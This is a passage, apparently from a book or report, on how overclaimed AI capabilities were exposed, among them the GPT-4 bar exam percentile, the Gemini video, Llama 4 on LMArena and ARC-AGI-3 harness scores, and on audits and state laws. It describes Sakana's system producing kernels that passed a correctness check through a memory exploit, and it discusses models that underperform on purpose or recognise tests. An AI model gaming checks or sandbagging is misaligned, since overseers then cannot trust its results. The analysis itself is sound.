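Most of the sellers the FTC pursued had one product to defend, but developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) make new claims with almost every release, usually as a test score or a demonstration. Outsiders exposed several of the best-known overclaims without waiting for a regulator, often within days.

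### OpenAI's text classifier, January 2023

On 31 January 2023 OpenAI released a free classifier for telling AI-written text from human writing. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that, on a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI called the classifier "not fully reliable", warned that it could give wrong answers with high confidence, and advised against using it as the main basis for a decision.

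If a university checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and these rates held, the classifier would flag 26 of the AI-written essays and miss the other 74. It would also flag 81 human-written essays, so about three in four accusations would be false.

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after releasing it, "due to its low rate of accuracy". It gave no new figures, but the error rates it had already published were high. OpenAI had released the tool partly to learn whether imperfect detectors were useful, so the withdrawal may reflect user feedback rather than a newly discovered flaw. The company had hardly overclaimed, since it published the error rates on the day of release. Workado, by contrast, advertised a much higher accuracy figure for a similar tool.

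### GPT-4 and the bar exam, March 2023

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers. A separate study had given GPT-4 a score of 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass everywhere that uses it, according to Tech Brew (2024). That study did not give a percentile. Examiners do not release bar results as percentiles either, as Fast Company Middle East pointed out, so OpenAI may have calculated the "top 10%" figure itself.

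Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a law degree from Harvard, tried to reconstruct the 90th-percentile figure. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), he found that GPT-4's score of 297 was close to the 90th percentile when compared with February results in Illinois. But many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Compared with a recent group of July candidates, GPT-4 fell to about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th on the essays. Among first-time takers, he estimated that it placed at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays.

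A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it can change a great deal while the score stays the same. Suppose that 62% of first-time candidates score below 297, as Martínez estimated, and that 97% of repeat candidates do (an invented figure). If one candidate in five is repeating the exam, the percentile is

0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 97 = 69

and if four in five are repeating it, the percentile is

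0.2 × 62 + 0.8 × 97 = 90

Martínez posted the first version of his paper on 18 May 2023, about two months after OpenAI's announcement. The researchers who conducted the original bar exam study rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so*. His exact figures are open to dispute because he had to estimate the percentiles from incomplete public data. His criticism of the February comparison is much harder to answer, because a group with so many people who have already failed is a poor sample of test-takers in general.

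OpenAI doesn't seem to have retracted the claim. In May 2024, Boing Boing pointed out that it was still in the first paragraph of the company's announcement. The narrower claim that GPT-4 could pass the exam holds even if Martínez's percentiles are right. Whether passing the exam shows that software has a lawyer's skills is a separate question of construct validity.

### Google's Gemini video, December 2023

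On 6 December 2023 Google released a video in which its new model, Gemini, appeared to watch a person's hands and talk about what it saw. Google stated in a footnote that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

Google had given the model still frames and typed questions, not video and speech, as Bloomberg Opinion first reported. Google then confirmed this to the BBC, which reported it in *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Google had also described its method on the day it released the video, in *How it's Made* (2023), a blog post for software developers that far fewer people were likely to read. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube by the time of the BBC's report.

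A model that follows live video has to detect important events itself. It doesn't have to do this when a person selects still frames for it, and it can't mishear a typed question. Gemini's answers could therefore be genuine even though the video exaggerated the model's abilities.

Google defended the video on these grounds. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of its chatbot, called it "completely real" on 11 December because all the prompts and answers were real, as Fortune (2023) reported. She was right about the answers, but the FTC's substantiation rule also covers implied claims, and most viewers would have concluded that Gemini could hold a live conversation about what it was shown. Outsiders got Google to explain the editing publicly within five days, but the company did not concede that the video was misleading.

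### Sakana AI's faster code, February 2025

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run. Sakana claimed the system's kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code written in PyTorch, a standard toolkit.

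Users on the social network X tried the kernels and could not reproduce the gains. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown and that Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI engineer, traced the problem to a mistake in the code. Sakana had tested each kernel for speed and correctness, but the system had bypassed the correctness check in some cases. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, likened this to marking one's own homework.

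Sakana described the flaw only as a "memory exploit". The Stanford researchers who run KernelBench, a test of AI-written kernels, describe a trick of this kind in Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. It can work like this:

1. The test program runs trusted code, which leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory.
2. The test program runs the new kernel, which does nothing.
3. The test program looks for the kernel's answer in the same part of the memory, finds the old one and marks the kernel correct.

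A kernel can run extremely fast because it does nothing. Sakana's system generated many candidate kernels and built on the ones that scored best, so if one exploited a loophole, later candidates were likely to exploit it too. A programmer working in good faith might never have found the loophole.

Simple arithmetic can catch some false speedup claims before anyone runs the code. If a task requires reading 2 gigabytes of data on a chip that can read 2,000 gigabytes a second, it must take at least a thousandth of a second. If the ordinary code takes four thousandths, no kernel can be more than 4 times as fast, so a reported 100-fold speedup points to a broken test.

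Sakana responded better than most. According to a copy of its statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, it credited the user @main_horse with finding the cheat, apologised, repaired its test and promised to revise its paper and results. The statement was circulating by 21 February, within days of the announcement.

### Meta's special version of Llama 4, April 2025

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. In its announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, it said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. Visitors to this website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. If one model leads another by *d* points, the expected share of votes for it is

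1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

The version that scored 1417 differed from the one people could download. According to Willison, after users raised questions, LMArena said on 8 April that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The customized version tended to give longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd by 11 April, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

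Meta had some defence, since LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the model Meta was giving away. Meta replied that it experimented with many versions, and it was LMArena that made the correction, by listing the public version and changing its policy.

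A second problem would have remained even if Meta had entered the right model. Votes record which answer people prefer, and people may prefer a friendly, well-formatted answer to a more accurate one. A model tuned for LMArena can therefore do well by learning the voters' tastes, much like an emotion classifier trained to agree with its labellers.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, October 2025

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of unsolved problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI used GPT-5 to look into problems from his list. Mark Sellke, one of the researchers, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the vice president of OpenAI for Science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's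 *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

Bloom called the claim that GPT-5 had solved open math problems "a dramatic misrepresentation" in a reply reported in Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025). On his website, "open" means only that he personally does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed that solved the problems.

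Sellke's wording was accurate, but Weil's, which differed by only a few words, was not. Bloom's list recorded only the solutions Bloom had read, and Weil treated it as a record of everything mathematicians had solved. Sellers of emotion recognition make the same mistake when they treat labellers' opinions as a record of what people felt.

The correction was quick. Weil deleted his post, most of the other posts also disappeared, and the researchers admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder. The accurate claim, that the program had found forgotten solutions in the literature, was less exciting but still worth making, because such a search can save a mathematician months of work on a problem that somebody has already solved.

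### Why outsiders found the errors so fast

Outsiders challenged the claims by Google, Sakana, Meta and Weil within days, and the bar exam figure after about two months. HireVue had sold automated assessments for more than five years before it stopped scoring faces, and in that time no outsider managed to test whether its scores were accurate.

The main difference was that outsiders could check the frontier developers' claims themselves. Anyone with the right chip could run Sakana's kernels, and anyone could read the papers GPT-5 had found, but outsiders had no such access to HireVue's software. Frontier developers also have many expert critics, some of whom work for competitors. Lucas Beyer was at OpenAI when he found the mistake in Sakana's code, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly called the Erdős episode "embarrassing".

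These cases probably make frontier developers' claims look easier to correct than they are. Nobody can quickly refute a claim about a model that only the company's staff have used, or about an unpublished internal test, so lists of corrected claims rarely include them.

### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026, seven months after the Erdős posts, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. This claim was much bigger than the earlier one, and it held up.

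The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With sides of one unit, the four corners of a square give four such pairs, while the four corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. In 1946 Erdős asked how fast the largest possible number of pairs grows as *n* increases, and conjectured that it grows only barely faster than *n*. More precisely, for any fixed number ε above zero, the count should eventually stay below *n*^(1+ε).

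Most mathematicians agreed with Erdős that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. The model found an infinite family of better ones, whose counts exceed *n*^(1+ε) for a fixed ε. Will Sawin of Princeton then improved the result to an ε above 0.014, according to MAA's *AI solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem*.

Because ε is only 0.014, the factor *n*^0.014 does not reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody could confirm the result by drawing the points and counting. Mathematicians had to follow the argument instead. Nine of them did, including Thomas Bloom, who had corrected Weil the previous October. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), gives a shorter version of the argument that they verified themselves and traces the argument's main ideas to earlier work in number theory.

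Scientific American reported that OpenAI asked for this companion paper, much as HireVue had hired its own auditors. The arrangement matters far less here because anyone with enough training can check the nine mathematicians' proof for mistakes, whereas readers of HireVue's audits could not see most of the evidence behind them. Sawin's improvement is further evidence that the proof is correct, because it is hard to improve an argument without understanding it.

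*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reportedly mentions that, after the unit distance result, Levent Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. [I know of no accepted proof of the hypothesis and haven't confirmed that the paper says this, so both need checking before this paragraph is used.]

### Why a proof can be checked and an emotion reading cannot

Each step in a proof has to follow from earlier steps or from results that mathematicians already accept. A reader can therefore check the proof for mistakes from its text, without knowing how the model works, what data the company trained it on or whether the company is honest.

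When software labels a job applicant "angry", there is nothing comparable to check. The software gives no reasons for the label, and whether it is right depends on what the applicant felt, which labellers can only guess. The applicant could say how she felt, but she may not know exactly, and if she wants the job she has a reason to say she felt fine.

The two claims also require different amounts of evidence. "Our model disproved this conjecture" is true if the model did it once, whereas "Our software recognises anger" is a claim about how often the software is right across many people and situations. Supporting the second claim would require a large sample, a reliable record of who was angry and a separate test for each group of customers. A developer that claimed its model "solves open problems in mathematics" in general would also need some of this evidence, since one proof does not show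 how many other problems the model failed to solve.

Many outputs of AI systems are harder to check than a proof but easier to check than an emotion label. People can run a kernel and compare its results with those of trusted code, although Sakana's experience showed that the comparison needs checking too. A percentile depends on the comparison group, and LMArena votes record people's opinions.

Experts can verify an AI model's output without verifying everything the company says about it. The solutions that GPT-5 found in October 2025 may all have been correct, but Weil was wrong to say that nobody had found them before. A mathematician could have checked every line without noticing that error. Similarly, the nine mathematicians could confirm that the unit distance proof was correct, but they could not tell from the proof how much help the model had or how many attempts it made. The proof's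 importance is also a matter of judgement. Several experts told Scientific American that a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically richer than a counterexample.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored both 100% and 70.3% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3. Faisal explains that both figures are correct because they come from different test setups.

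ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. On each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number that people needed when they first played. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a score of 100% means the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The model also loses points for solving a level in more actions than the baseline, so the 70.3% doesn't mean it failed three games in ten.

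The two setups differ in the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It carries forward any notes the model writes, but not the model's private reasoning from earlier turns. The adapted harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps that reasoning and summarises long histories so the model can continue using them.

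OpenAI had objected to the setup of the ARC-AGI-3 test in July 2026. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and summarise old turns. ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that a common setup kept the comparison between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

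OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own measurements later supported that score. When GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways and at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. These are some of the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

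| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The same model scored between 17.5% and 99.9% on the same games. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness and hardly any in the adapted one. The best adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best standard run. In the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that cannot think privately puts more into the notes it is allowed to keep.

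Harnesses can do much more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that made models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened in the game and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% with the standard one. Part of that gain may have come from generous scoring, because when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues replayed it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

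The 100% is the relevant GPT-6.2 Astra score for someone choosing a model for long tasks in OpenAI's own products, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool keep the model's reasoning by default. The adapter also gives the model no hints about the games. Meta's entry on LMArena differed in an important way, because the version that earned the score was not the one Meta offered.

Which model is "the best on ARC-AGI-3" depends on the test setup. In the standard harness, which is more relevant for comparing companies, Faisal reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But in the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which gives a single figure for each model, GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.72%.

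OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened by claiming that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", without mentioning the condition attached to that score or the 62.7% result. ARC Prize published both figures on the day of the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize also cautioned that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and that even a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence.

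### Mythos and claims of danger

Developers sometimes claim that a model is dangerous, which is also a claim about what it can do. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It said it did this because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. A sceptic might suspect that the restriction was a sales technique, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very capable.

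Hacking ability includes both finding flaws in software, such as a missing password check, and writing attacks that exploit them to break in. These two skills need different evidence. Researchers can verify an exploit fairly easily by running it against a copy of the program and seeing whether it gets in.

A gain in finding flaws is harder to establish, even when every flaw is real. Suppose a model reports 200 possible flaws in a company's software. If 150 are false alarms and the engineers already knew about 40, the model has found 10 new ones. If an older tool with the same budget would have found 8 of those, the practical gain is 2. A company that announced "200 flaws" would have said almost nothing about the benefit. HireVue faced the same question of incremental validity about its analysis of faces. Answering it here requires testing the older tool on the same software.

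A model can help attackers without finding new flaws if it can exploit known ones that many organisations have been slow to fix. Anthropic could reasonably restrict the model before the evidence was complete, because releasing a dangerous model would be much harder to undo than delaying a safe one. The claim that the model benefited the selected organisations is harder to support, because that benefit depended more on finding flaws they did not already know about.

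## Which checks could catch an overclaim before it is relied on

The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview could at least try it on their own software before depending on it. Job applicants had no such chance with HireVue or Retorio, because employers had already bought the software before applicants encountered it. Outsiders usually corrected a claim only after somebody had relied on it.

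One reason may be that people who write rules for AI seldom ask whether it works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, called this the functionality assumption. They found it in ethics guidelines that addressed the risk of criminals misusing AI products but hardly mentioned products that fail, and in research that trades accuracy against fairness, which makes sense only if the model is already accurate. They noted that audits of hiring software mostly checked for compliance with the four-fifths rule and rarely mentioned validation.

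Their argument matters in practice because a product that doesn't work has no benefits for a regulator to weigh against its drawbacks. When a product does work, the regulator has to weigh the two, and people will disagree about the answer. Asking whether a product works also makes existing law easier to use. American discrimination law, for example, expects a hiring tool to predict what it is supposed to predict, before anyone asks whether it harms one group too much.

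Raji and colleagues selected 283 failures between 2012 and 2021 from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, and sorted the causes into impossible tasks (such as Harrisburg's software for predicting criminality from faces), engineering mistakes, failures after release, and false or exaggerated claims. The collection shows the range of ways AI can fail but not how often it fails, because a database of controversies leaves out products that worked without controversy.

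The paper called fears of losing control of very intelligent AI "extremely premature", a judgment that also looks dated now that models have disproved a conjecture most mathematicians believed. Checks now need to catch developers understating a model's capabilities as well as sellers overstating a product's.

### Evidence and criteria before the sale

The simplest check is a file of evidence that the seller assembles, at its own expense, before making a claim. American advertising law already requires this evidence, but the seller doesn't have to show it to outsiders unless a regulator asks. Buyers could also ask for it, and Raji and colleagues suggest that buyers write performance requirements into their purchasing rules.

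The seller decides what goes into the file, and even a long file can contain poor studies. Raji and colleagues cite a review of 81 non-randomised studies that compared image-reading software with medical experts. The median number of experts per study was four, and more than 90% of the studies did not give full access to their data and code.

Setting a success criterion before the test makes it harder to pick flattering results. The seller or buyer writes down which version of the product to test, on whom, against what outcome, and which result would count as failure. This costs almost nothing, and it requires little access as long as someone outside the company holds a dated copy.

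Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on a test of 200 questions, and each version would score 70% in the long run. Luck alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 percentage points. If the versions' lucky guesses are unrelated, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.87 standard deviations above 70%, which is 76%. A developer who had to name one version beforehand would expect to report 70%.

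Fixing the wrong criterion, such as 95% agreement with labellers, doesn't help.

### Hidden questions and what they measure

An outside body can also write test questions, keep them secret and run the test itself. NIST does something similar for facial recognition, and its results contradicted IntelliVision's advertising. A public agency, a charity or the developers have to pay for such a test. The testers need only the finished product and the details of which version and settings they are testing.

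Keeping test questions secret matters because published ones can end up in a model's training data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) discusses GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because they had seen some of the originals. Even without such leaks, developers gradually adapt their methods to any test they use repeatedly, so somebody has to keep writing new questions.

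A test with hidden questions can still measure the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues reviewed how well language-model benchmarks (standard tests) support the claims based on them. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then examined the remaining papers and kept 445.

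| What the paper did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were for concepts whose meaning experts dispute, such as "harmlessness". A developer who advertises a high harmlessness score has much the same problem as a company selling "engagement" scores.

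The 16.0% is worrying because small leads are often luck. If one model gets 84% on a 200-question test and another gets 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, a rough 95% range for the difference is

4 ± 1.96 × 3.8 ≈ 4 ± 7.5 percentage points

so the second model may well be the better one.

Bean and colleagues also relied on judgement. For the 46 papers that had two reviewers, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is near the bottom of the range for HireVue's human evaluators. The review's percentages are therefore approximate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it doesn't show whether those are better or worse.

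*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes up an older idea from psychology. Tests that claim to measure the same ability should rank models similarly, and should agree less with tests of other abilities. In the simplest version, a model's score on test *j* is

score = λⱼ × ability + error

where λⱼ says how strongly the test reflects the ability. If all the quantities are in standard units and the errors are unrelated, two tests should correlate at λ₁ × λ₂. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, that is 0.72. If two tests of "mathematical reasoning" correlated at only 0.2, at least one of them would probably deserve a different name. High agreement is less conclusive, because the tests may share a flaw, as labellers can.

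### Audits with access

Auditors can examine evidence that outside tests don't reveal, such as training records, internal results and the decisions managers made about them. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) reported that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users. When developers did share private information, they could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

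Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues count the review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an evaluation group, among the first audits at level one.

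The company under audit usually pays the auditor, which creates a long-standing conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard frauds as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their money from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI would also have only a few large clients. The proposed remedies include disclosing financial ties, finding other ways to pay auditors and creating a body to supervise them. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for assessments, but the conflict of interest they describe applies to their own employers too.

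An honest audit can still miss the disputed claim, as HireVue's did. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding about a frontier system may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which it holds.

The proposal covers claims about safety and security. An auditor following it might examine whether a medical chatbot makes dangerous mistakes, but would have little reason to check OpenAI's claim of a "top 10%" score on the bar exam.

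### Researchers, courts and buyers

Independent researchers need less access than auditors. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California used Amazon's Rekognition, at its default settings, to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of police mugshots. According to Raji and colleagues, the software falsely matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. But Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it hadn't known it should change the default. The ACLU had therefore tested the product much as a customer might use it.

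Researchers, newsrooms or their funders pay for work like this. A company can obstruct it by closing accounts or threatening to sue, so Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. This protection would have helped with HireVue's face scores only if the company had also been required to let researchers see them.

A lawsuit can force a company or government to open its files, but usually only after harm has occurred. When a new formula in Idaho cut assistance for people with developmental disabilities, the state told the ACLU of Idaho that the calculation was a trade secret. A class action won a court order requiring the state to disclose it. The formula's makers had thrown out two-thirds of their historical records because of errors and data that made no sense. Claimants and their lawyers bear most of the cost and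 risk of a lawsuit. Raji and colleagues reported in 2022 that defective software had never led to a verdict under product liability law, which lets people sue the maker of a faulty product.

Buyers can run their own trials, and they know their own conditions best. A trial takes staff time and requires records of the correct answers to check the results against. It does not help if the buyer ignores the results. New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

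The British Home Office acted on voice recognition results without first running a trial of the technology. In 2015 a testing company used it to look for people who had sent someone else to take their English exam, and classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to validate the results and had not yet obtained an expert opinion. Experts later estimated the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, about 340 to 10,200 tests were wrongly classified as invalid.

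### The checks against four earlier claims

The table applies each check to HireVue's face scores, Retorio's personality scores, Workado's 98.3% accuracy and the score of 1417 that Meta announced with Llama 4.

| Check | HireVue | Retorio | Workado | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence file | Yes, if it showed what faces added to words | Doubtful, since agreement with human impressions might look like evidence | Yes, because the students had published the lower figures | Yes, if it named the version tested |
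| Criterion fixed in advance | Yes, if it set a minimum gain over words | Yes, if scores had to stay the same when the background changed | Yes, if it specified customers' kind of writing | Yes, if it specified the public version |
| Hidden items run by outsiders | No, because the software was closed to them | Yes, with clips like the journalists' | Yes, with ordinary prose | Only if they tested the public version |
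| Audit with access | No, since neither auditor tested face scores | Yes, if the auditor altered the clips | Yes, from the training data | Yes, because staff knew which version they had entered |
| Protected research | Only with access to scores | Yes, as the journalists showed | Yes | Yes, since anyone could download the model |
| Complaints and lawsuits | Added pressure but did not test the scores | Unlikely, as an applicant sees one interview | Yes, but after the claim had gone | Users' complaints worked within days |
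| Buyers' trials | Unlikely, as rejected applicants disappear | Yes, with a borrowed bookshelf | Yes, with texts of known authorship | Yes, by trying the public version |

The second row looks better in hindsight than it should. Few people would have thought to test the effect of bookshelves before the Bavarian journalists did, and Retorio would hardly have suggested that test itself. Outsiders therefore need a say in what counts as failure, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures.

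The HireVue column has the fewest unqualified successes. The most useful evidence was a comparison of predictions with and without facial data, which only HireVue could make. A buyer could have asked for it years before the company announced that facial data added almost nothing.

### What American state and city laws require

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer who uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and must publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares selection rates or scores across sexes and racial groups. The law sets no minimum result and doesn't require the auditor to check whether high scorers do the job better, which is the gap Raji and colleagues described.

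Three states have since passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they must also disclose any involvement of outside evaluators.

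SB 53 prohibits a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophe means a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving expert-level help with a biological weapon, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks.

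This law would therefore prohibit a false assurance that a model can't help anyone make such a weapon, but not a false claim about the model's bar exam percentile. Its wording also seems to cover exaggerated danger, so a developer who invented a catastrophic risk for publicity could be violating it too.

SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it is less strict than the substantiation rule, which requires evidence before a claim is made. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that companies would be safest not discussing catastrophic risk at all. Large developers can't avoid it entirely, because they have to publish summaries of their risk assessments. But the objection has some force for interviews, where nothing requires an executive to speak frankly.

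New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same rule on false statements, with the same exception. A large developer can also face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. People harmed by a false statement can't sue under the act.

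Neither state requires an audit. According to a California Legislature analysis, a State Assembly committee wanted annual audits to start in 2030, so that the auditing industry would have time to develop, but later amendments removed the requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had pushed for audits in New York too.

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind.

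The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted ones. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient.

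The auditor must check compliance with a section of the act that includes a rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor with access to internal test results could therefore catch a developer that publicly understated a danger. But much of the audit concerns whether the developer followed a framework it wrote itself, so a company could do well in the audit by writing an undemanding one.

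None of these laws covers ordinary claims about what AI can do. The state laws don't apply to a seller of personality scores, because the company and the model it trained are too small, and New York City's law covers only bias. The FTC, state consumer law and buyers remain the checks on those claims.

### What changes with frontier models

A company could sell the same emotion classifier for years, but frontier developers frequently replace or adjust their models. If a developer released a new version every two months, auditors who came once a year would examine only one in six releases while it was new. The state laws partly address this by requiring a new report with each new or substantially modified model, but the developer writes that report.

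Frontier developers also have more complicated incentives than Retorio, which had a strong incentive to overstate what its software could do. A frontier developer has the same incentive when it talks to customers, but it may prefer a low score on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon. It may also exaggerate how well its safeguards prevent misuse.

Low scores need different evidence. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its settings, so a developer that wanted to hide an ability could simply test it badly. Bean and colleagues mention research in which models' best results came from answers they rarely gave. Suppose a model produces a working attack in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries 10 times has an 82% chance of seeing no success at all, while a criminal who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one:

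1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A claim that a model can't do something should therefore say how hard the testers tried, and with what tools.

Models may also recognise that they are taking a test. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to perform badly on purpose. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because a model may notice that a question looks like part of a test even if it has never seen that question before. Auditors would need to compare test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use and examine how the developer trained it. The state laws require a developer to report some incidents in which its model deceives the developer, but they exclude deception in a test designed to provoke it.

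Some of the most capable models may never go on sale, so outside researchers and buyers can't test them. All three states require large developers to send officials summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, so officials would have to notice any overclaim themselves.

### The case against heavy proof duties

A validation study costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. A $1 million study would take 20% of a year's revenue from a start-up with sales of $5 million, but 0.2% from a company with sales of $500 million. If the law required such a study before every sale, large companies would comply, but many small ones would give up, including some with better products. Customers would also wait longer for useful tools. Delaying software that helps doctors find tumours by a year would harm patients,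 though nobody could later identify which ones.

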